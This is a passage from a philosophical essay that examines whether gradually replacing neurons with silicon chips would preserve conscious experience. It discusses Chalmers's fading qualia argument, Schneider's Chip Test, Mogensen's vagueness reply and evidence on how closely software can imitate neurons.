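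One theory of consciousness allows a person's experience to differ from their judgments about it, even in a healthy brain. According to local recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, a visual experience arises when areas of the visual system send signals back and forth, whether or not the rest of the brain uses the result. Other theories tie experience more closely to what a person can report. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a conscious state is one that the brain makes widely available to its other processes. Schwitzgebel observes that people will normally be able to introspect their conscious experiences if global workspace theory is right, but that this is less clear if local recurrence is enough for consciousness.

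Lamme's theory does not by itself help Joe's defenders. It allows for experiences that a person has but cannot report, while Joe reports experiences that he does not have. More importantly, signals going back and forth are part of a brain's functional organization. If the chips pass signals around the visual system just as the neurons did, Joe's recurrent processing continues, and if visual experience requires nothing else, his is as vivid as ever. Anyone who predicts that it fades would have to add that the loops must run through living cells.

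None of these cases combines intact function, full attention and massive error about present experience. Block himself writes, in another sentence that Schwitzgebel quotes, that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". This supports Chalmers less than it seems to, because nobody has ever had part of their brain replaced with a functional duplicate. We would have found no precedent for Joe even if such a replacement would always make a person like him.

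### What would it show to carry out the swap?

One way to try to settle the matter is to perform the operation and ask the patient. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a procedure of this kind, the Chip Test, in 2019. Udell and Schwitzgebel explain that her reason was practical. People may someday be able to replace their brains with more durable silicon, and if silicon cannot support consciousness, this would be a form of suicide that their friends and family would never detect. Schneider takes the possibility seriously because the chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter so much to life, and might matter to consciousness too. She also notes that the brain does much sophisticated work without consciousness, such as when a practiced driver handles a car.

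In Schneider's test, doctors temporarily suppress the activity of a small region of your brain while a chip takes over its function, and you introspect. If part of your experience has disappeared, you report it and the doctors stop. If everything seems as it was, they replace the next region, until the whole brain is silicon. The chips have to be small so that no single replacement removes a region that some theory considers crucial to consciousness. Schneider trusts your report after one small part has been replaced, but not the reports of a fully silicon person.

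A bad result alone would not show that silicon was at fault, because the engineers might have built a poor chip. Schneider would blame silicon only after a long run of failures. She also sets aside sham chips designed to deceive the rest of the brain, because she thinks they would be hard to make.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that honest engineers would produce the same deception without intending to. In their example, a chip replaces a region that normally hosts the experience of thirst. The engineers have designed it to send the signals that the region would have sent, including its replies to the introspection module, so after careful reflection you would conclude that you still feel thirsty, whether or not you did. Proceeding slowly does not help, since people sometimes fall into error more easily when it happens gradually.

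They call this an audience problem because almost nobody who needs the test should find it convincing. Optimists about silicon consciousness don't need it. Skeptics who think introspection is infallible will doubt that the partly silicon subject is introspecting, and those who think it is fallible will doubt that the subject is introspecting accurately.

A little probability theory makes the difficulty precise. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly it does so. To update the odds between two hypotheses, one multiplies them by this ratio:

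odds after the report = odds before the report × (probability of "no change" if experience stays ÷ probability of "no change" if experience fades)

A functional isomorph reports "no change" whether its experience stays or fades, so the report has probability 1 in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who began by thinking experience three times as likely to stay as to fade should still think so afterward. Asking the patient again after each of a hundred billion replacements does not help, because each report multiplies the odds by 1.

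Schneider would point out that her chips are not exact isomorphs. She thinks silicon will never match neurons at the finest scale, though it might match the brain at a coarser one. We could not then be certain in advance what the subject would report, so the report would carry some information. If the subject complained that colors had faded, we would learn that the chip had changed how the brain works, since otherwise the subject would have said what they always say. But what the subject says depends on how the chip behaves, which is a question for physics and engineering. People who think organization is enough for experience and people who think living tissue is necessary can agree completely about how a given chip will behave. If they do, they assign the same probability to every possible report, so no report can favor either side.

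A defender of the biological view might hold that consciousness has effects in the brain that silicon could never reproduce, and predict that patients would become confused or fall silent as chips replaced their neurons. If the patients went on talking normally, that version of the view would be refuted. But the swap could not refute the version that Chalmers's arguments address, in which behavior stays the same and only the experience changes.

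Schneider designed the test for people to take themselves. A patient whose experience remained vivid would have that experience to go on, not just their own words, and perhaps that would be enough for them to know that they were still fully conscious. But they could not pass this knowledge on to anyone else, because a patient whose experience had faded would be just as confident and would give the same reasons. Nor would it help someone deciding whether to have the operation, since they could predict that they would wake up convinced it had worked, whether it had or not.

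The audience problem weakens Schneider's test more than it weakens Chalmers's argument, because Schneider needs the reports of partly silicon people as evidence, while Chalmers's argument relies on claim (4) itself.

Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the test. Some theorists think that consciousness depends on a particular pattern of processing inside the brain, which an artificial copy might lack even if it behaved normally. An engineer who copied a whole brain at once might reproduce its behavior with a system that passed signals only forward, without the feedback that living brains have. Replacing the brain one region at a time would make the missing feedback easier to notice, because each chip has to work with the living tissue around it. The test would then check whether the chips had preserved the brain's organization, and anyone who used it as a test of consciousness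 would already have to believe that consciousness depends on that organization.

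## Must experience either fade or vanish at one step?

Doubts about Joe's introspection matter only if somebody like Joe would exist. Claim (3) is supposed to guarantee this, but it assumes that every subject in the series either definitely has some particular experience or definitely has none. Many ordinary words have no sharp boundary, and "conscious" may be one of them.

### Is this the paradox of the heap?

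In the sorites paradox, a million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying this rule 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. One could argue in the same way that because Chalmers is conscious, and replacing one neuron never makes a conscious being unconscious, Robot is conscious. Nobody should accept this argument, because the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion about sand.

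Chalmers replies that sorites arguments work by ignoring a continuum. He accepts that there could be one, but rejects the cases in the middle for an independent reason, Joe's mistakes. He therefore doesn't need the premise that one neuron cannot make the difference. Mogensen agrees, but points out that Chalmers elsewhere finds something odd in the idea that adding a single element could make a system conscious.

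This means Chalmers does not commit the fallacy, but the sand example suggests another way for something to disappear. Halfway through, what remains is some grains that may or may not count as a heap, rather than a faint heap.

### Indeterminate experience

Mogensen thinks experience could disappear like this. He proposes that a subject in the middle of the series neither determinately has nor determinately lacks the original vivid experience, and determinately has no other. It would then be indeterminate whether they have any experience at all, and no subject at any stage would determinately see a tepid pink.

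To make sense of this, Mogensen begins with theories on which a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false. Philosophers call this a truth-value gap. Supervaluationists explain these gaps in terms of sharpenings, which are the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. One can add that the more sharpenings a sentence is true on, the higher its degree of truth.

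Suppose a surgeon replaces a brain in 1,000 equal steps, and the line between having the original experience and having none can acceptably be drawn after any step from 400 to 599. At step 450, 150 of these 200 places still lie ahead. "The subject has the original experience" is true if the line is drawn at one of those 150 places and false if it is drawn at one of the other 50, so it is 75% true.

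| Step | Lines still ahead | "The subject has the original experience" | "The subject has some other experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | True | False |
| 450 | 150 | 75% true | False |
| 500 | 100 | 50% true | False |
| 550 | 50 | 25% true | False |
| 600 | 0 | False | False |

At step 450, the subject sees bright red at full strength on 150 of the lines and nothing on the other 50. The percentages therefore do not measure how vivid the experience is.

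Experience also does not vanish at any particular step. The sentence "The subject has the experience at step 450 but not at step 451" is true on only one of the 200 lines, so it is not true. The same applies to any other pair of neighboring steps.

Joe's massive error disappears too. Wherever we draw the line, the subject at step 450 is either right about their vivid experience or, like Robot, has no experience to be wrong about. They may still mistakenly insist that they are definitely conscious. Mogensen sees no problem in this, since Robot makes a similar mistake by assumption. Chalmers's generalization about introspection is based on people who are clearly conscious, and we have no undisputed cases of indeterminate consciousness to compare them with.

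Mogensen relies on the biological view to argue that the middle of the series is indeterminate rather than faded, since a theory of vagueness does not show this by itself. He supposes that a person's whole experience at a moment is a pattern of activity across the brain, in line with evidence from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene that conscious experience involves "a coherent brain-scale assembly" of neurons. (Dehaene thinks an artificial version could be conscious.) As chips replace neurons, the pattern's material changes, but it never turns into a different pattern. It just becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. Mogensen compares the subject to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

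This explanation suits a physicalist who thinks that an experience simply is a pattern of brain activity. It helps a dualist much less, because a dualist needs a law of nature connecting living tissue with experience. It is hard to see how such a law could depend on a word as vague as "brain". If it depends on a precise quantity, such as the proportion of living neurons, Chalmers can ask again whether experience fades as that quantity falls or vanishes at one step.

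### Can it be indeterminate whether someone is conscious?

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares asking whether someone is conscious to asking whether a light is on. The light may be bright or dim, but if it shines at all, it is on. Simon accepts that experience can be more or less intense but denies that "she is conscious" can therefore be more or less true.

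His argument begins with ordinary vague words. If a man is a borderline case of "tall", some description of him, such as "five feet ten", lets a competent speaker see why. Simon holds that every borderline case has such a description. But no physical description, however detailed, could let us see why something is a borderline case of consciousness, because we can conceive of a zombie that fits the description and definitely has no experience. Descriptions of falling asleep, or of a sound growing quieter until one is no longer sure of hearing it, do not help either, because they are compatible with experience stopping at a definite moment.

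Simon's argument draws heavily on Michael Antony, who held that grasping a vague concept requires being able to imagine a series of cases that differ in some relevant respect, as heads differ in how much hair they have. Antony could find no feature that would vary in this way for consciousness. Having a point of view would not work, because it already implies being conscious, and our concept of consciousness does not specify which physical features matter. Simon considers Antony's version vulnerable, partly because such a strict requirement might imply that even "bald" is not vague.

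In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) replies that people who find borderline consciousness inconceivable are usually trying to imagine what it would be like, and that they are bound to fail because there is not determinately anything it is like. They resemble someone who looks for borderline baldness through a filter that shows only determinately bald people. He thinks Antony and Simon reveal, at most, limits in our present concept of consciousness. People in 1500 might have wrongly expected gold to shade into lead and life to have a sharp boundary, but they could still talk about gold and living things.

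Schwitzgebel also argues directly for borderline cases of consciousness. Unless everything is conscious or nothing is, there must be either a sharp boundary or borderline cases. Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. If crossing a sharp boundary made a big difference to experience, we would expect many other things to change at the same moment, as they do when water freezes. People falling asleep or going under anesthesia do not always show such a change. If crossing it made only a tiny difference, some creature would have the smallest possible speck of experience, which he calls a luminous penny. But it is hard to say which creature that could be, since even a lizard has complex vision and is unlikely to experience only a single gray dot.

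Both options look even worse in the replacement series. The organization stays the same throughout, so no change in it could mark a big loss of experience. If the loss were tiny, the last conscious subject before Robot could tell apart countless shades of color while having almost no experience. Chalmers can accept all this because he thinks no experience is lost. It is a problem for people who think both that consciousness has a sharp boundary and that Robot is not conscious.

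Michael Tye has tried to keep consciousness sharp by attributing a simple, contentless kind of it to the basic constituents of matter. According to a review of his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye holds that a larger system has this consciousness only if its parts form representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought. The reviewer objects that Tye admits it can be vague whether a representation is poised, so the point where consciousness begins would be just as arbitrary. The reviewer also suggests that our conviction that consciousness is sharp may resemble the old belief in a vital force, which an organism either had or lacked. Biologists have dropped that belief, and we now accept viruses as borderline cases of life.

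Mogensen adds that assuming consciousness to be sharp comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases. Intuitions about an inner light do not seem strong enough to outweigh that reason, particularly since they would also make it hard to say where consciousness began in evolution.

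### A hidden line

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover, so on their view the vivid experience ends at one particular step. Supervaluationists face a milder version of this difficulty. Each of the 200 lines falls at some step, so "there is some step at which the subject loses the experience" is true on all of them, although no sentence that names the step is true.

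For readers who cannot accept this, Mogensen argues that a sudden loss need not be absurd. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time until there is no sentence left on the page. The writing gets fainter, but every copy that is still a sentence describes the socks as bright yellow. Experiences also represent things, such as the players' uniforms. Replacing neurons might gradually degrade the state that carries this content, called the vehicle, but leave the content intact until the vehicle is gone.

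Joe would then still see bright red uniforms and correctly judge them to be bright red. He would probably not notice that the vehicle was in poor condition, because people who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky generally end up attending to the blue of the sky. Mogensen claims only that awareness of anything else about an experience is rare or difficult, not that it is impossible. Chalmers is in a weak position to object, since he too identifies the felt character of an experience with certain representational properties it has.

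The analogy explains why a sharp cut-off need not require a strange law of nature. When the writing becomes too faint to be a sentence, all that changes is that some marks no longer count as one. Someone who identifies experience with brain activity can say something similar about the last neuron that makes a difference. A dualist cannot, because if experience is something further, a sharp cut-off means that the whole experience of a basketball game disappears when one neuron is replaced, which is the discontinuity Chalmers found incredible.

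Mogensen thinks his analogy works better than the mathematical model with which Sebastián and Martínez defend a sudden loss. In their model, the vividness of an experience, H, changes over time at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. While L is between −0.25 and 0, H can remain at a stable level somewhere between about 0.71 and 1. If L then falls even slightly below −0.25, this stable level disappears and H drops to zero. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He also points out that H still changes continuously, so on its way from 0.71 to zero it must pass through 0.3. As with Chalmers's balanced pencil, the intermediate stages may be brief, but they still occur.

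### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order in which the surgeon replaces neurons has not mattered so far. Suppose the surgeon first replaces all and only the neurons that carry visual information. A defender of the biological view might expect Joe to hear the crowd and feel his headache as before but to see nothing. Joe would still believe that he saw bright uniforms, at least on a functional account of belief. The defender cannot excuse this error by appealing to vagueness, because Joe would be determinately conscious and determinately without visual experience.

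Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe would lose only his sight. He relies on an assumption he calls neural holism, which is that the activity behind a sound or a pain is conscious only because it belongs to an overall pattern of brain activity. If Joe's overall pattern still counts as brain activity, he has the whole original experience, including the colors, and if it does not, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any given part of the experience.

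Holism does not imply that people who go blind through damage to the visual cortex lose all experience. Their remaining neurons still form a complete pattern of brain activity, though one without visual information, whereas Joe's remaining neurons are only part of a pattern that includes visual information, and the rest of that pattern is in silicon.

Mogensen does not discuss a problem that holism creates for the biological view. Suppose the visual neurons make up a fifth of the brain. The surgeon would finish replacing them at step 200, long before the first of the 200 lines. It would then be determinately true that Joe sees bright red, although chips do all of his visual processing. Many people who doubt that silicon can support experience would expect a silicon visual system to change what someone sees. The holistic version of the biological view implies that it would not, if enough of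 the rest of the brain is alive.

Mogensen derives neural holism from the more general claim that a person's total experience is basic and its parts are conscious only because they belong to it. This claim would explain why everything a person experiences at one time forms a single experience. Chalmers accepts it with some caveats, so he cannot easily attack Mogensen's reply by denying it. Others might reject holism because they favor a local theory of consciousness such as Lamme's, but Mogensen argues that those theories also undermine Chalmers's assumptions about introspection. He concedes that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism, and cites an argument by Geoffrey Lee that does not depend on a local theory.

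In a draft from March 2024, Mogensen called his reliance on holism "the greatest weakness of the proposed response". The reason, found in the published paper, is that an opponent can reject holism, unlike vagueness, without begging the question against the biological view. Some supporters of the biological view also reject holism. Block, whom Mogensen considers arguably the view's most prominent supporter, favors a theory much like Lamme's, so he has to defend the view by accepting that Joe's introspection would fail. Mogensen's reply therefore escapes the dilemma mainly for physicalists who are also holists.

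### Losing experience piece by piece

In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah describes the kind of loss that holism rules out. He imagines removing parts of a brain, rather than replacing them, and giving the rest exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. The remaining part works as before, but it shrinks as more is removed. Mallah thinks its consciousness could neither vanish suddenly nor stay the same, so it must become more and more partial.

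He illustrates this with arithmetic. A whole brain works out that 23 plus 45 equals 68. A partial brain without the parts that handle the final digits works out only that twenty-something plus forty-something equals sixty-something. Its inputs are the same as if the rest of the brain had done its share, so it does not know that anything is missing and believes it has added two-digit numbers. Similarly, a partial brain with no visual system could still believe that it sees.

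Mallah, a functionalist, argues against Mark Bishop, who had used the fading qualia argument against Chalmers. Bishop imagined replacing the parts of a conscious computer with parts that merely run through a fixed sequence of states, like the lamps that play back a recording. He argued that if experience could not fade in Chalmers's series, it could not fade in this one either, so a recording would be conscious. Chalmers answered that these replacements would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so it would not be left with false ones. Mallah finds this answer inadequate when the parts responsible for beliefs about experience are still intact. He concludes that a conscious system can be wrong about its own experience, and suggests that opponents of functionalism could say the same of Joe. On their view, only the living part of Joe's brain would be conscious, and his experience would shrink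 as that part did.

The dilemma remains on this picture, because Joe is still badly wrong about what he experiences, even though he loses whole regions of experience instead of brightness. Anyone who adopts the picture therefore has to give up claim (4). Mallah's example makes such errors more plausible, because a functionalist cannot say that the missing visual system is still producing experience. But the example is not an exact precedent for Joe, whose functional organization is intact. A partial brain has lost much of its organization, and Chalmers can call it impaired for that reason.

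### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) suggests that Joe could have exactly the same experience as Chalmers, only less of it. He argues that if two brains are in identical states of severe pain, there are two pains rather than one. Otherwise there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in agony, since this would not add to the amount of pain in the world. The quantity of an experience can therefore change while its quality stays the same.

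He then argues that the quantity need not be a whole number. He describes a computer that would be conscious if it ran a certain program reliably, but whose components follow their rules only 99% of the time. About one in 23,000 runs of a thousand operations would contain no errors. He then supposes that the components become less and less reliable until their outputs are completely random, and considers only the runs in which every output happens to be right. The computer runs the program when its components are reliable, but random components only reproduce the program's outputs by chance. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would stop at some exact level of reliability. It would not disappear bit by bit either, since every part is affected equally. He proposes that a run at an intermediate level of reliability might produce, say, 0.85 of a stream of experience.

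If replacing neurons had the same effect, Joe would see the uniforms as brightly as ever and would not be mistaken about them. Mogensen objects that Bostrom still has to explain what happens at the end of the series. Either the quality of the experience survives every decrease in quantity, in which case Robot is conscious, or it survives until the quantity reaches zero, in which case a vivid experience disappears at the last step.

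Chalmers objected to sudden disappearance mainly because it would need a discontinuous law. Bostrom can reasonably reply that the quantity of experience could shrink to zero continuously, so that by the last step there might be only a billionth of a vivid experience left to lose. Whether this is better than sudden disappearance depends on whether a billionth of an experience makes sense, and Bostrom explains the idea only by analogy with the difference between one sufferer and two.

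More seriously, nothing in the proposal connects the quantity of experience with the material a system is made of. Bostrom's fractions come from components that are unreliable or only partly separated, whereas Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. Bostrom also assumes in his examples that running the right program is enough for experience, and on that assumption Joe would have the full amount. Bostrom claims only to have undercut one argument for organizational invariance, and he says the principle may well be plausible on other grounds.

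Bostrom mentions that one could instead call it indeterminate whether the unreliable computer is running the program. If the same were said about Joe, Bostrom's proposal would be close to Mogensen's. But Mogensen can explain why silicon would matter, since each chip makes it a little less clear that the activity in Joe's head is the activity of a brain.

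## Could a neuron be replaced by a functional duplicate?

Claim (2), that small swaps which preserve function lead from a person to a China brain, requires a chip that does everything the neuron it replaces did for the cells around it. The arguments about Joe assume such a chip is possible. Several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that anything except a neuron could do a neuron's job.

Their objection differs from Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on biological realizers as well as roles, because Block can grant that a chip fills the role perfectly. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), denies that it would. He writes that the usual nonbiological candidates "will not do the same things", and he regards his own view as a kind of functionalism. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a system does limits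 what it can be made of. For example, the brain's pinkish gray color is not one of its functional properties, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate would be impossible.

### What the chip would have to do

Chalmers counts a whole neuron as one component, so the chip does not have to copy everything inside the neuron. If a process in the neuron changes what other cells do, now or later, the chip must cause the same changes. If the process never affects anything else, the chip can omit it. Someone who still thinks the process is necessary for experience is defending the biological view, not questioning whether the replacement is feasible.

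| What happens in a living brain | What a chip would have to do |
|---|---|
| Nitric oxide spreads through cell membranes | Detect and release it throughout the nearby tissue |
| Molecules pass directly between neurons | Accept and supply the same molecules |
| Many cells together produce electric fields | Help to produce the fields and respond to them |
| Some spikes protect the neuron from its own waste | Send those spikes too, although the chip needs no protection |
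| Neurons form new connections and lose old ones | Connect to new cells and disconnect from others |
| Neurons change through use | Change its own responses in the same way |
| Signals arrive at particular moments | Keep to the neuron's timing |

Most signals pass between neurons at synapses, so an engineer would know where to put sensors for them. Nitric oxide is harder to handle. It affects how synapses change, and neurons, glial cells and blood vessels all release and absorb it. Seth, who takes the example from Cao, says a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of locations. Block adds that neurotransmitters can spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and that many kinds of molecules flow through direct connections between cells called gap junctions. In a passage quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023),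 Block says such mechanisms may be impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, though he then sets the problem aside for the sake of argument.

These difficulties are greatest where chips meet living tissue. A brain made entirely of silicon would need no nitric oxide, only a running record of how much there would have been at each place. But halfway through the series, the remaining neurons still respond to the gas itself, so the chips have to supply it. A silicon isomorph might therefore be possible even if no series of working hybrids could lead to it. Organizational invariance would then imply that the isomorph was conscious, but the fading qualia argument could not support this.

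Metabolism raises a similar problem. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels showing that some spikes protect neurons from a buildup of damaging molecules called reactive oxygen species. A chip does not need this protection, but other neurons receive these spikes along with the rest. The chip would therefore have to calculate when a neuron in its place would have needed to fire, which would require it to model part of a metabolism but not to have one.

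Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on the large-scale electrical rhythms seen in an EEG. In an experiment he describes, researchers showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies normally preferred the larger object, but the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive. The flies then attended more to the smaller object, and rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

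This links the rhythms to attention, but they might only accompany it. A chip that copies the brain's organization has to reproduce them only if they affect when neurons fire. Block has also asked Godfrey-Smith why the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on our experience if these rhythms matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

A chip would also have to change its connections over time. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, estimates that a cortical neuron receives about 10,000 synapses and has about 100,000 nearby axons it could connect to. Only about one in ten of its synapses has a substantial effect at any time, and the others may be available for later use. A chip permanently wired to the neuron's current connections might work well at first but fail to learn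 as the neuron would have.

Seth and Cao use the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment to explain why brains might be so hard to copy. Evolution builds new functions on top of old ones, so the parts come to depend on one another in ways that no engineer would have planned. Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used a process modeled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

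Thompson's circuits were made of silicon, so entrenchment isn't limited to living tissue. It makes any physical system hard to copy in a different form, even on another piece of silicon. But evolution may also favor parts that are easier to separate. Beniaguev suggests, on what he admits is a loosely grounded hunch, that modular parts evolve faster because each can improve without disrupting the others. He regards the spike as a common interface between neurons. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, also appeals to the modularity of metabolism in arguing that Godfrey-Smith fails to connect metabolism with experience.

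Finally, Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If a chip had to work at that level of detail, it might be physically unable to keep up with the neurons around it. But it would not need that much detail if a simpler calculation gave the same results.

### How closely can software imitate a neuron?

In 2021, Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how much calculation this might take by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. A network with one hidden unit could match a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Matching the simulated rat neuron required seven layers with 128 channels each and the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

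The network predicted the simulated neuron's spikes to the millisecond, with a score of 0.9911. This means that, given a random millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it didn't, the network assigns a higher spike probability to the first 99.11 percent of the time. Much of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, NMDA. When the researchers removed it from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

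The original network had about 10 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with slowly fading memories that predicted the same simulated neuron's spikes about as well with 53,000 parameters. A version that grouped neighboring inputs, as the branches of a neuron do, needed only 8,000. The first network was therefore large mainly because of its design. If every neuron in a human brain could be imitated with 8,000 parameters, the whole brain would take about 690 trillion.

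These networks imitate a simulation, however, and the simulation may differ from a living cell. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, trained software to imitate detailed simulations of three types of human neuron. They measured how much the software differed from the simulations and how much the simulations differed from recordings of the cells.

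| Type of neuron | Voltage error, software against simulation | Voltage error, simulation against recording | Error in number of spikes, simulation against recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin | 1.7% | 13.0% | 42.5% |
| Somatostatin | 1.9% | 15.4% | 34.8% |
| Vasoactive intestinal peptide | 2.7% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

The software matched the simulations much more closely than the simulations matched the living neurons. The size of the gap between the simulations and the neurons is uncertain, because the researchers had only one or two recordings per cell. Their test was also easier than replacing a neuron would be. They applied steady electric currents and measured the voltage in the cell body, so the software did not have to account for thousands of synapses or for chemicals in the surrounding tissue.

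The results for speed are more encouraging. The detailed simulation took about 3.6 seconds to produce one response, while the software took about a thousandth of a second. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a different shortcut that reproduced the voltage of a detailed simulated neuron from the hippocampus up to ten times faster. A replacement might therefore not need to simulate every molecule. But these are all computer programs, and connecting one to living tissue would also require a way to sense and release chemicals.

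### Does the swap have to be feasible?

Organizational invariance would not be refuted if silicon could not do what neurons do, because the principle is conditional. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with it. But the conditional form does not protect Chalmers's argument for the principle, which needs a replacement series.

He replies that a merely technical obstacle, such as a lack of room for the chips, would not weaken the thought experiment. Room may not be a serious problem, because a radio signal travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a neuron's replacement could do its calculations in a building across town. But the sensors for nitric oxide would still have to sit among the cells.

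Chalmers adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems. He thinks it would be arbitrary to accept organizational invariance only for those systems. A critic can answer that the choice of pair matters. Replacing neurons with slightly modified neurons might be possible, but it would reveal little about silicon. Replacing one kind of silicon with another would not help either, unless we already knew that one of the two systems was conscious.

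Seth objects more generally that we can learn little about the actual world by imagining things that its laws probably rule out. This is a serious objection to Chalmers, whose conclusion is about natural possibility. If the laws of nature rule out Joe because no chip can replace a neuron, we don't need to explain his impossibility by supposing that experience never fades in isomorphs.

### Is a close approximation good enough?

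The feasibility objection is strongest when a duplicate has to be perfect. Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. In the copy, a process might take a millisecond longer, or two processes might be slightly less synchronized. These are functional differences, even if they are usually too small to matter.

Chalmers answered this in *The Conscious Mind*, and he later raised the passage with Godfrey-Smith at a talk. Random noise affects neurons, so the same operation can have a range of outcomes. If a chip's response falls within that range, the neuron could have produced it too. Chalmers concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating our cognitive capacities.

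The recordings of human neurons give some idea of how wide the range can be. For one type of neuron, Ghafourpour and colleagues report that the software failed to fire in 1.9 percent of cases where the simulation did. The corresponding variation between repeated trials of the living neurons was 20 percent. The software's error in whether a neuron fires at all is therefore small compared with the neuron's own variability.

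Godfrey-Smith replies that comparing single responses leaves out changes over time. Neurons change as a result of their own activity, so they do not respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. In his earlier paper, he says this sensitivity to history provides the raw material for learning and so is more than noise. A chip that gave an acceptable response each time might still change differently from the neuron, and these differences would accumulate.

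A chip's error could be too small to notice in any single spike and still add up to more than the neuron's random variation. Suppose that each spike changes the strength of a synapse by a random amount, typically about 1 unit up or down, and that the chip's changes are on average 0.01 units too large. After n spikes, the random variation has grown to about √n units and the chip's error to 0.01n units. The two are equal after 10,000 spikes, which a neuron firing ten times a second would produce in about 17 minutes. After that, the error is larger.

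Chalmers could require a better chip that matched the neuron's average response, the variation around it and the way both change with use. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes an attempt to model the whole range of a neuron's responses instead of a single best guess. When the responses fall into distinct groups, a model trained to give one answer may give an intermediate response that belongs to none of them. The better chip would not behave exactly as the neuron would have, but neither would the same neuron if one could run its history again. Small errors need not accumulate forever, since brains have mechanisms that keep their neurons' activity stable.

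Godfrey-Smith is right that a chip must reproduce how a neuron changes, as well as what it does at a given moment. But small differences in function do not by themselves explain a large loss of experience. Suppose Joe's chips are slightly inaccurate, so he pauses a few milliseconds longer before he praises the bright uniforms. If his experience has nearly disappeared, he is still badly wrong about it, and the chips' slight inaccuracy does little to make this more plausible. Chalmers can therefore apply much the same argument to close functional approximations.

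To avoid this, a critic has to say that the differences become large, or that small ones matter a great deal to experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks the person's behavior and inner workings would change more and more as the surgeon replaced neurons. If those changes also affected what the person said and believed about their experience, losing it would resemble falling asleep, and the person would not have to be massively mistaken about it. Evidence from single neurons does not show whether this would happen, because nobody knows how the errors of billions of imperfect chips would combine.

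### What happens to the two thought experiments

If neurons cannot have functional duplicates in another material, claim (2) is false and the other three claims can all be true. Joe, whose experience would have had to fade, could not exist, and organizational invariance might apply only to brains. The principle would still imply that two brains with the same neural organization have the same experiences even if their molecules differ, but it would give us no reason to expect consciousness in silicon.

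The China brain would also fail to be an isomorph. If the citizens copied only the spikes, they would leave out the effects of diffusing chemicals and electric fields, as a chip that did the same would. They could keep records of these effects too, but if no artificial system can reproduce a brain's organization exactly, neither can a crowd. The China brain's lack of experience would then not be evidence against organizational invariance. Cao says the same about Blockhead, Block's look-up table, and Aunt Hilary, Douglas Hofstadter's intelligent ant colony. She thinks philosophers are wrong to describe them as having the right functional organization.

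A reader commenting on Mogensen's paper adds that the crowd has details that a brain lacks. These make the reader less confident that the crowd would be conscious, but the reader doesn't think they settle the matter.

Infeasibility weakens Block's original argument less than Chalmers's, because Block only needs the crowd to be metaphysically possible. A functionalist who thinks a crowd could have experience by copying a person's psychology, without copying every neuron, also can't answer Block by pointing out that nitric oxide is hard to reproduce.

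How much detail a duplicate needs is partly an empirical question. Seth describes measures that test whether knowing the small-scale details of a system improves predictions of its large-scale behavior. For a computer running software, knowing these details normally doesn't help, because engineers designed it that way. If the same is true of the brain above the level of molecules, imperfect chips might preserve everything relevant to behavior. But the citizens of the China brain could then ignore the same details, so a crowd with the right organization would also be easier to build.

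## From silicon neurons to a population of people

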